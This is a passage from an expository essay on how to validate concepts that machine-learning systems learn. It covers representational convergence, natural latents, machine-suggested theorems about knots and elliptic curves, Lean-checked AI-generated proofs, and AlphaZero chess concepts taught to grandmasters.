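An overlap of 0.16 is well above chance, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Some other measures of similarity have a more serious problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these can give high scores to unrelated networks if the activations are long compared with the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck. Gröger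 and colleagues correct for both effects:

1. Calculate the best score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and calculate the best score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times to find a score that chance rarely exceeds.
4. Count only the part of the original score above that level.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a common measure of the overall arrangement of activations, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbourhood overlap. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It also found a trend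 with model size in a global measure that uses links between inputs instead of distances, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026).

Even the agreement about neighbours may be quite coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be just another car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a much larger collection, the closest match might be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million samples, the overlap in neighbours for one pair of models dropped from 0.135 to 0.008.

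The test becomes stricter as the collection grows, because ten neighbours are a tiny fraction of 15 million items. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours as the collection grew, the overlap held steady. But pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement under the strict test, so the drop isn't only an effect of the measure. Longer captions helped, but the gains mostly stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

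It is less clear whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levels off among language models that do better on reasoning tests, although the trend partly continues on two measures of language ability that the original study used. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. They too found much less agreement between image and language models than between models of the same kind.

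All these scores are averages over a whole activation space, so they give little information about any particular concept, especially a rarely active one. Shared categories such as "car" and "dog" can produce most of the overlap. The "Rosetta Neurons" that Huh and colleagues mention are closer to the evidence needed for validation. They are individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in several different image networks.

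### Natural latents

A theory of which variables different systems should share would help here. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer one for latent variables, which are variables that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

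$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The first is mediation, which means that once we know Λ, learning one part doesn't help us predict the other. The second is redundancy, which means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and we toss it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The first batch helps us predict the second only until we know the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches. We can also work out the bias from either batch alone by checking whether heads or tails came up more often, with less than one chance in a billion of being wrong. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

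The translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about both batches. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but Bob's may be nothing like Alice's. It might, for example, describe how the metal is distributed inside the coin. If Alice's variable is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's can calculate the value of hers, because each batch contains the information in Alice's variable and all the information the batches share has to go through Bob's.

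The theorem also works in the other direction. Bob could use the complete record of either batch as his latent variable, since both records satisfy mediation. For Alice's variable to be a function of whichever record he chose, it has to be recoverable from either batch. If hers recorded both the bias and the result of the tenth toss, it would still satisfy mediation, but Bob's variable could omit that toss and predict just as well, so hers might not be a function of his. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

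The conditions need only hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. We can't determine the exact bias from a thousand tosses, but the more common side is usually the same in two batches of tosses. After seeing one batch, we have on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. The theorem then guarantees that somebody who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

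### From coins to neural networks

As far as anyone knows, real networks meet these conditions only loosely. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are coins, dice and gases, and they say that natural latents don't always exist. If we split a news article into two halves, we can usually work out the topic from either half, so the topic roughly satisfies redundancy. But the halves also share an author, a style and a cast of people, so knowing the topic doesn't make them independent. A variable that also included these would satisfy mediation better, but it would be harder to recover from each half and would probably not be a single direction.

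The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob's network has a direction for Alice's variable or ever uses it. A function can be extremely complicated, so the network might contain all the information in the variable without doing either. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that systems with limited room for information will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates.

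The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is especially important for concepts that no human holds. If people lack the information in a network's natural latent, they must either predict the data worse than the network does or fail to fully explain the connection between its two parts. Ophthalmologists who couldn't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina were in that position. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation in such cases, where we would most want one.

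### Shared data and concepts found only once

Most large models learn from overlapping collections of human text and pictures, so they may agree on a variable because it reflects the world or because people write about the world in certain ways. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect the coarse agreement between images and text because internet data overlaps. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems converge on humanlike representations even if other kinds are possible. Keeping only the variables that many models share may therefore unintentionally favor familiar concepts. Agreement between two chess programs trained separately through self-play, without human games, would be better evidence for an unfamiliar concept.

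Agreement between networks also doesn't establish what their directions represent. Two networks could both track question marks instead of questions, and a perfect match between their directions wouldn't reveal it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation unless they have a further criterion for what a representation is about.

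A match also doesn't show that either network uses the variable. To test this, researchers could translate the direction from one network into the other and swap its value in both. If the outputs changed in corresponding ways, that would be evidence that each network uses the variable.

A failure to find agreement is harder to interpret, because the second network may be too weak to have learned the concept, or its training may never have required it. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that perform well at many tasks, and accept that a specialised system may rely on shortcuts that no other system shares. If only the strongest chess program has a certain concept, researchers can't confirm it by examining weaker programs. They could retrain the strongest program from a different seed, but the new version would have the same design and training method, and so might have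 the same artefacts.

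## Proof as a check on patterns found by machine learning

When machine learning points to a pattern among mathematical objects, people can check it without a second network by stating it exactly and trying to prove it. A proof covers every case, including those nobody has examined, and it holds whether or not anyone found the pattern natural beforehand.

### A new measurement of knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians compare knots using invariants, quantities that stay the same when somebody bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has exactly one hyperbolic geometry (a curved geometry in which a triangle's angles add up to less than 180 degrees), so any measurement of that geometry is an invariant of the knot. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, an integer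 that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Nobody knew of a link between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for one:

1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%.
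2. They calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement, and three numbers stood out.
3. They trained a new network on those three numbers alone, and it did as well as the first.
4. They combined the three numbers into one new quantity, the natural slope. A straight-line model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time.

For the second step, they averaged over all the knots x in a dataset X. If L is the network's error and x_i is one measurement, its importance is

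$$r_i=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The three numbers describe a tube around the knot. If we thicken the knot until the tube touches itself, the tube's surface has a flat geometry, and cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, the meridian, goes once round the tube, and the other, the longitude, goes once along the knot. Written as complex numbers μ and λ, they give

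$$\text{slope}(K)=\text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

where Re means the real part. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and grows in size as the parallelogram leans over. For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.9279 and μ is 0.7237 + 1.0160i, so the slope is about 1.83.

The slope was usually close to twice the signature, σ. Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the gap between the slope and 2σ is never more than a constant times the knot's hyperbolic volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, and the two main ones contained about 2.7 million knots between them. But the team disproved the conjecture with counterexamples built from braids of a special form.

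Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give a recipe that shows what went wrong. Take a suitable knot with three strands running side by side in the same direction, and give the bundle q full twists. Up to a fixed amount, the slope becomes −9q and the signature −4q, so the gap between the slope and twice the signature grows like q. The volume, however, stays below a fixed limit. They proved a corrected inequality:

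$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)| < c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

- σ(K) is the signature of the knot K.
- vol(K) is the hyperbolic volume of the space around the knot.
- inj(K), the injectivity radius, measures how cramped that space is at its narrowest. A ball of this radius fits around any point outside the tube without running into itself.
- c is a constant that is the same for every hyperbolic knot.

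Adding twists creates a very short loop in the space around the knot, so the injectivity radius shrinks and the right-hand side grows. For most knots the radius isn't especially small. The theorem establishes only that some c exists, but the largest value Davies and colleagues needed for any knot they examined was 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough.

The proof also explains why the slope and the signature are linked. Every knot is the edge of some surface, much as a soap film spans a loop of wire. For each knot, the team constructed a fairly simple surface whose edge winds round the knot about as many times as the slope. By an older theorem of Gordon and Litherland, the signature is half that winding number plus a correction, which is small if the surface is simple.

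In their second case, about polynomials attached to pairs of permutations, they proved only that one way of splitting up a certain graph gives the right polynomial. They conjectured that every split of the same kind does too. A computer confirmed this for about three million graphs, but that isn't very reassuring after what happened with the knots.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. Its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Number theorists also count solutions modulo a prime p, which means using only the numbers 0 to p − 1 and replacing each result with its remainder after division by p. This curve has seven solutions modulo 5. The number a_p is p minus the number of solutions, so here a₅ = 5 − 7 = −2.

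Researchers had trained classifiers to predict the rank of a curve from a list of its a_p values, and these worked surprisingly well, according to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026). That led He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov to ask how the rank affects the a_p values. They took a large set S of curves with the same rank and similar conductors (the conductor is a number that roughly measures how complicated a curve is), and averaged a_p over the set for each prime:

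$$\bar a(p)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{E\in S}a_p(E)$$

The averages rise and fall in waves when plotted against p. The pattern is called a murmuration, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make. A single curve doesn't show the waves. The waves keep their shape if p and the conductors grow in proportion.

Mathematicians then tried to prove that the waves are real, and succeeded first for relatives of elliptic curves. Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, credits Zubrilina with a proof for modular forms (highly symmetric functions) of squarefree level. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) lists further proofs for Dirichlet characters, for modular forms of level 1 and for Maass forms of level 1. All these proofs use trace formulas, which let mathematicians calculate averages over a family. Elliptic curves correspond to modular forms with rational coefficients. *Murmurations for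 elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) says rigorous work has concentrated on the wider families because trace formulas are available there.

Cowan has proved a version for elliptic curves themselves, ordered by height (the size of the numbers in their equations), but the proof assumes the ratios conjectures and other unproved hypotheses. As of November 2026, no one had proved an explicit formula for the waves of elliptic curves. The strongest theorems are therefore about related families rather than the curves in which people found the pattern.

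The concept also changed. Researchers had trained the classifiers to predict rank, but the direction of the waves seems to depend only on whether the rank is odd or even. Mathematicians now mostly work with the root number, which is either +1 or −1. If the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is true, the root number should be +1 when the rank is even and −1 when it is odd.

### What the theorems leave open

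A theorem about knots would be true even if nobody had trained a network on them. It therefore says nothing about whether the network calculated the slope. The straight-line model matched the network's accuracy, which suggests that the slope contains most of what the network had learned about the signature. But two models can each be right 78% of the time and be right about different knots. To test the use claim, researchers would have to find the slope in the network's activations and change it, and a proof about knots can't replace that experiment. (People can also prove things about a network's own accuracy, but only for very small networks so far.)

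Proof doesn't eliminate rival descriptions either. Davies and colleagues proved a second theorem about a slope corrected using certain short loops in the space around the knot. The corrected slope differs from the signature by at most a constant times the volume, and this bound doesn't depend on the injectivity radius. Theorems relate both slopes to the signature, and the network might have learned either one or something in between.

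A theorem can also be true without explaining the pattern that prompted it. The knot inequality limits the size of a gap but doesn't determine how often a prediction will be exactly right, so it doesn't explain the 78% figure. The murmuration theorems describe averages over many objects, whereas the classifiers succeeded on individual curves.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Specialists can read the knot proof, unlike the one Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published in 1976, which nobody could read in full. Appel and Haken showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and checked these using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

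The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem, so the evidence for the theorem was partly an experiment with a machine. He argued that if mathematicians accepted the theorem, they had changed what they meant by "proof". He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon at first proves his results but later only reports that he has verified them, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians have to trust Simon, but Tymoczko held that our reasons are still empirical.

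Paul Teller replied that surveying is how we check that something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that people also rely on fallible calculation when they check a long proof by hand, so the computer added nothing new in kind. Teller's distinction seems right to me about correctness, but it doesn't address what else people want from a proof.

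William Thurston, whose work made hyperbolic geometry central to the study of knots, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He thought people wanted to understand why it was true, and the computer proof didn't help them. Early in his career he had proved many theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. He concluded that they wanted understanding more than answers, and later put more effort into explaining his methods. His point is about the value of a proof rather than its validity, and it leaves open the separate dispute over whether an explanation requires that someone grasp it.

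Proof assistants address Tymoczko's worry better than Thurston's. In Lean, the one mathematicians now use most, a proof is a program, and a small core of code checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Georges Gonthier completed such a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, in an older system, Coq. Readers no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's original programs, but the proof was no easier to understand.

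Formal checking can still help people understand a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help formalising a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's because he was not completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin and others formalised it in Lean, and Scholze said the process taught him what made the argument work. But the people formalising it had to discuss the ideas with him, which nobody has to do when an AI system writes both the proof and the Lean code.

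### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

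OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. For *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), an outside researcher compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's repository. Anyone with a computer can repeat this kind of check, which is an advantage over asking referees to read hundreds of manuscripts.

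Mathematicians' reactions to the release varied widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose computations had done much to clarify the murmurations, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean version. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem of his and found it unintelligible. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* recounts that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose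 of mathematics, a concern close to Thurston's.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written proof it was translated from may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this claim, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, so the check did not reveal the error in the original proof.

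Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The written proof bounds a certain function using four more derivatives than the bound itself involves. The Lean code uses five, so it proves a weaker estimate. The two also use different methods to bound the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

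A Lean proof covers a new concept that appears in the statement of the theorem. But if the concept appears only in the written argument, the Lean proof may have reached the same theorem without it, in which case the proof gives the concept no support.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for such devices in 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems were famous. An AI system read each group, picked out up to three candidates and compared them with earlier work. A candidate counted as "new" if the search found no precedent, even if its parts were classical. One "new" device comes from a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The device is a way of adding noise that rarely changes the output of an honest decoder but exposes a large class of others. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of this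 result, but Xie did not run it.

These verdicts are provisional, because an AI system made them and didn't always do a fresh search of the literature. Xie also found rediscoveries of known ideas that the manuscripts didn't cite, so "no precedent found" is weak evidence of novelty. None of the 38 groups yielded a new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, which Scholze introduced and mathematicians have since used across number theory. The most promising sign is Xie's report that one manuscript's lemma about three-layer circuits leads to a further result about circuits with any fixed number of layers. The proof of that result is to appear separately.

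### Agreeing on what a statement means

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches what they meant. Lean's main library defines 1/0 as 0, which is convenient and causes no contradiction, but a reader who didn't know this could misread a theorem about division. Mathematicians can catch such problems with familiar objects because they know how those objects should behave. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles, came with a Lean version. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists still have to check the disproof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.

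A formal definition of a concept that no human holds would be exact, but there would be no prior meaning to compare it with. Researchers could instead calculate the defined quantity for many inputs and check whether it matches the variable in the network. This would use prediction, as usual, to test the claim about what the variable represents. The theorem would then establish that the defined quantity has a certain property in every case.

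Familiarity also affects which patterns reach the stage of proof. The knot network received measurements that mathematicians had already defined, so any pattern it found had to be a combination of known quantities. Davies and colleagues recommend pursuing conjectures that seem interesting and plausible and, ideally, suggest a way to prove them. This is sensible because there are endless true statements, most of them worthless, but a conjecture about an unfamiliar quantity will rarely seem interesting or plausible, or suggest a proof.

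Once a theorem is proved, people judge the new definition in it by its links to older mathematics. The natural slope matters to topologists because it helps to predict which spaces they can make by cutting out the tube around a knot and gluing it back differently, and because it limits how simple a surface in four dimensions can be if the knot is its edge. An unfamiliar concept without such links would probably go unused, even if its theorem were equally sound.

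People can't prove claims about most concepts that networks learn. Proof requires exact definitions and agreed rules, which exist in mathematics, in parts of computer science and in some games. Computers have worked out the best play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, so people could prove a claim about those endings by checking every case. They can't check every case for a plan in the middle of a game, because there are far too many positions. There are no axioms for photographs of the retina. A researcher could prove something about a mathematical model of the eye, but would then need evidence that real eyes behave like the model.

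## Teaching the concept to people and to other networks

Players can learn a chess plan from examples and try it in new positions even when nobody can prove that the plan is sound. Teachability is the degree to which learning a concept helps with new cases that require it. It is an attractive test for concepts that no human holds because learners don't need to have the concept beforehand or name it afterwards.

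The main evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concept vectors from the program and taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first reported the study in a 2023 preprint, and Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), adds details and caveats.

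### From rejected moves to concept vectors

AlphaZero consists of a network and a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero follows the best line it finds.

Schut describes how the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a wide range of openings, then picked out 3,974 positions where two late versions chose different moves. Both versions were stronger than any human, so a plan that only the stronger one found was unlikely to be in chess textbooks. In each position, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected.

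Let **z**⁺ₜ be the network's activation t moves into the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. The researchers looked for the vector **v** that solves

$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j} \;\text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

Here ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in **v**, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. The inequality requires the chosen line to score at least as high along **v** as every rejected line. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

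A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so here we also require a gap of at least 1. Suppose that after one move the chosen line gives (3, 1, 4) and the rejected line (1, 1, 3), and that after two moves they give (2, 5, 4) and (3, 5, 2). The differences are (2, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 2). The smallest vector with a gap of at least 1 both times is (0.2, 0, 0.6). The middle number is the same for both lines each time, so it gets no weight.

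A vector that satisfies the inequalities from a single position is only a candidate for a new concept. The researchers searched layers of 16,384 numbers each, and one position gives far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, whether or not it means anything. A chosen line also differs from a rejected one in many ways at once.

The researchers tested whether the method can recover real concepts by trying it on some that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the vectors for chess pieces satisfied their inequalities in 99% of new cases, those for strategic themes in 92%, and those for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish in 76%.

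They also amplified the vectors for strategic themes to see whether AlphaZero's moves would change. The amplified activation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

where α sets how much of the activation to replace and β, which they set to 0.01, keeps the push small. Each theme, such as vacating a square, had 100 positions with known solutions. Amplifying a theme's vector could help the network find more of them, and the vectors that had done best on new cases helped most. The comparison was with the unaltered activation, so an equally large push in a random direction would have been a useful addition. The researchers ran this check only on the human-labelled themes. It is evidence that the method can find directions that influence AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't test the use claim for any of the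 new concepts.

### A student network and a novelty score

To decide which candidates were worth a grandmaster's time, the researchers first tried teaching them to another network:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games where the chosen line scored higher along **v** than a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes.
2. As the student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
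3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, going through them 50 times.
4. They measured how often the two versions agreed on the remaining prototypes.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% limit on the student's initial agreement, so the removed candidates were not necessarily all impossible to teach.

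On the reported concepts, students trained on prototypes learned much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The prototype-trained students reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so part of the benefit was general. The prototypes may be more instructive positions regardless of the concept they share.

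One experiment in the thesis gives better evidence that the lessons were specific. Schut linked concepts that tend to be present in the same positions, trained students on one concept, and tested them on five linked and five unlinked ones. After she subtracted what random training achieved, the students did significantly better on the linked concepts than on the unlinked ones. She shows this for two concepts.

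A second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one of the layers they studied, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. They then took an equal number of basis directions from each set and checked how well each could rebuild a concept vector:

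$$\text{novelty} = \lVert\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{human}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{AlphaZero}}\rVert^2$$

The vectors with hats are the best approximations from each set. Suppose the directions from human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and those from AlphaZero's games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) then has a novelty of 0.64, because the human directions can't reproduce its second number and AlphaZero's can reproduce the whole vector.

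The researchers kept a vector if its novelty was above zero for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is fairly lenient because it sets no minimum margin. AlphaZero's games may also have an advantage, since the vectors came from them. Human games also don't show everything people understand, since a grandmaster may know a plan but rarely get a chance to play it.

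### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase they tried to solve the puzzles, and in the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third they tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase, and the players received no name or description for any concept. Each player saw 24 to 32 different puzzles, or 36 to 48 counting the first set twice.

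| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The thesis gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16 puzzles. The journal version gives the total as 15 but reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16 better.

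On one concept, a grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before the lesson and 2 of 4 after it. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the player developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero took a seemingly pointless detour, using the bishop to provoke a pawn move from Black before retreating it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king position, so several moves later White can give up the queen and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn push in front of its own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural".

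Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept behind these two plans uses tactical motifs to reach strategic and preventive goals, but concede that exactly what the plans have in common isn't immediately clear. Their description would fit a lot of strong chess. The lesson consisted entirely of examples, so even a clear success would not have tested a claim about the concept's content.

### What else could have raised the scores

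Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 for this average seems too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and even the least varied changes that fit these figures have a standard error of about 0.32.

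Even with the larger error, the average of 0.85 is well above zero, but a simpler calculation gives weaker evidence. If the lessons had no effect and rises were as likely as falls, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises between 5% and 6% of the time. Results for single concepts mean very little, because a player who learned nothing and had a one in four chance of solving any puzzle would improve by two or more puzzles out of four about 10% of the time.

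Even if the gains are real, it is unclear what the grandmasters learned, because neither the preprint nor the journal version describes a comparison group. Schut says that the study had no baseline on an unseen concept, so the players may have learned to look for the kind of move a chess engine would consider. She doubts that this matters much for players who already work with engines constantly, and adds that it would be useful to learn anyway. But a general lesson of this kind wouldn't show that any of the 13 vectors stands for a distinct concept.

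The marking is also a problem, because a move counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. A player would have got no credit for finding an equally good alternative, and could have got full credit by learning to guess AlphaZero's style without understanding the plan.

The same rule may also have hidden some learning. In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else. Schut attributes this to overthinking and suggests that they fell back on strategies they knew better. A player whose score fell may therefore have noticed the new idea but not trusted it. Chance may also explain a lower score, since there were only four puzzles before the lesson and four after it.

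Go offers far more data, though no controlled lessons. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before, and these became associated with better play. So people can plausibly learn from such programs on a large scale. But professionals could also have memorised sequences that the programs often play, and the study can't trace the improvement to any concept inside a network. Because a Go program rated the moves, those in the style of such programs may also have received higher ratings.

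### Separating the concept from imitation

A stronger trial with two concepts, A and B, could go like this:

1. Assign players at random to study prototypes of A, prototypes of B, or AlphaZero's moves in random positions, for the same amount of time.
2. Test everybody on new puzzles from both concepts, mixed with ordinary positions and with positions that look like A but where A's plan fails.
3. Use a different strong engine to measure how much each move gives away, instead of counting matches with AlphaZero.
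4. Add transfer tasks where copying moves doesn't help. Players could judge which of two positions scores higher along the vector, or change a position so that the plan stops working.
5. Repeat the tests with new positions several weeks later.

If the players who studied A learned it, they should beat both other groups on A's puzzles but not have a similar advantage on B's. Players who had only learned to make surprising moves would do badly on the positions where A's plan fails. In the bishop puzzle, for example, a player who understood the plan would know that the queen sacrifice depends on Black's pawn move. The delayed test would show whether the players had kept the concept or had only been relying on a fresh memory of AlphaZero's style.

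Suppose scores on A's puzzles rise from 25% to 50% in the group that studied A, and from 25% to 42% in the group that studied random positions. Then 17 of the 25 points come from general practice, and 8 come from the concept. To detect an 8-point difference reliably, the researchers would need about 600 attempts in each group, and more if attempts by the same player tend to succeed or fail together. The four grandmasters made 51 attempts in total after their lessons. Researchers could recruit more players among strong amateurs, but amateurs may be unable to learn concepts that are difficult even for a world champion.

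To test a description, the researchers could add a group that reads it and sees no examples. If this group did better on A's puzzles than a group that read a plausible but wrong description, that would be some evidence for the content claim. The group could still have learned something true that the network doesn't use, as ophthalmologists may have when they learned to tell men's retinas from women's.

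### Students that are networks

A network can learn concepts that no person could, and it is convenient to experiment on. Researchers can give each of a thousand copies of the same student network a different lesson, whereas a grandmaster can't forget one lesson before starting the next. But a student network may also learn something that the lesson doesn't appear to contain.

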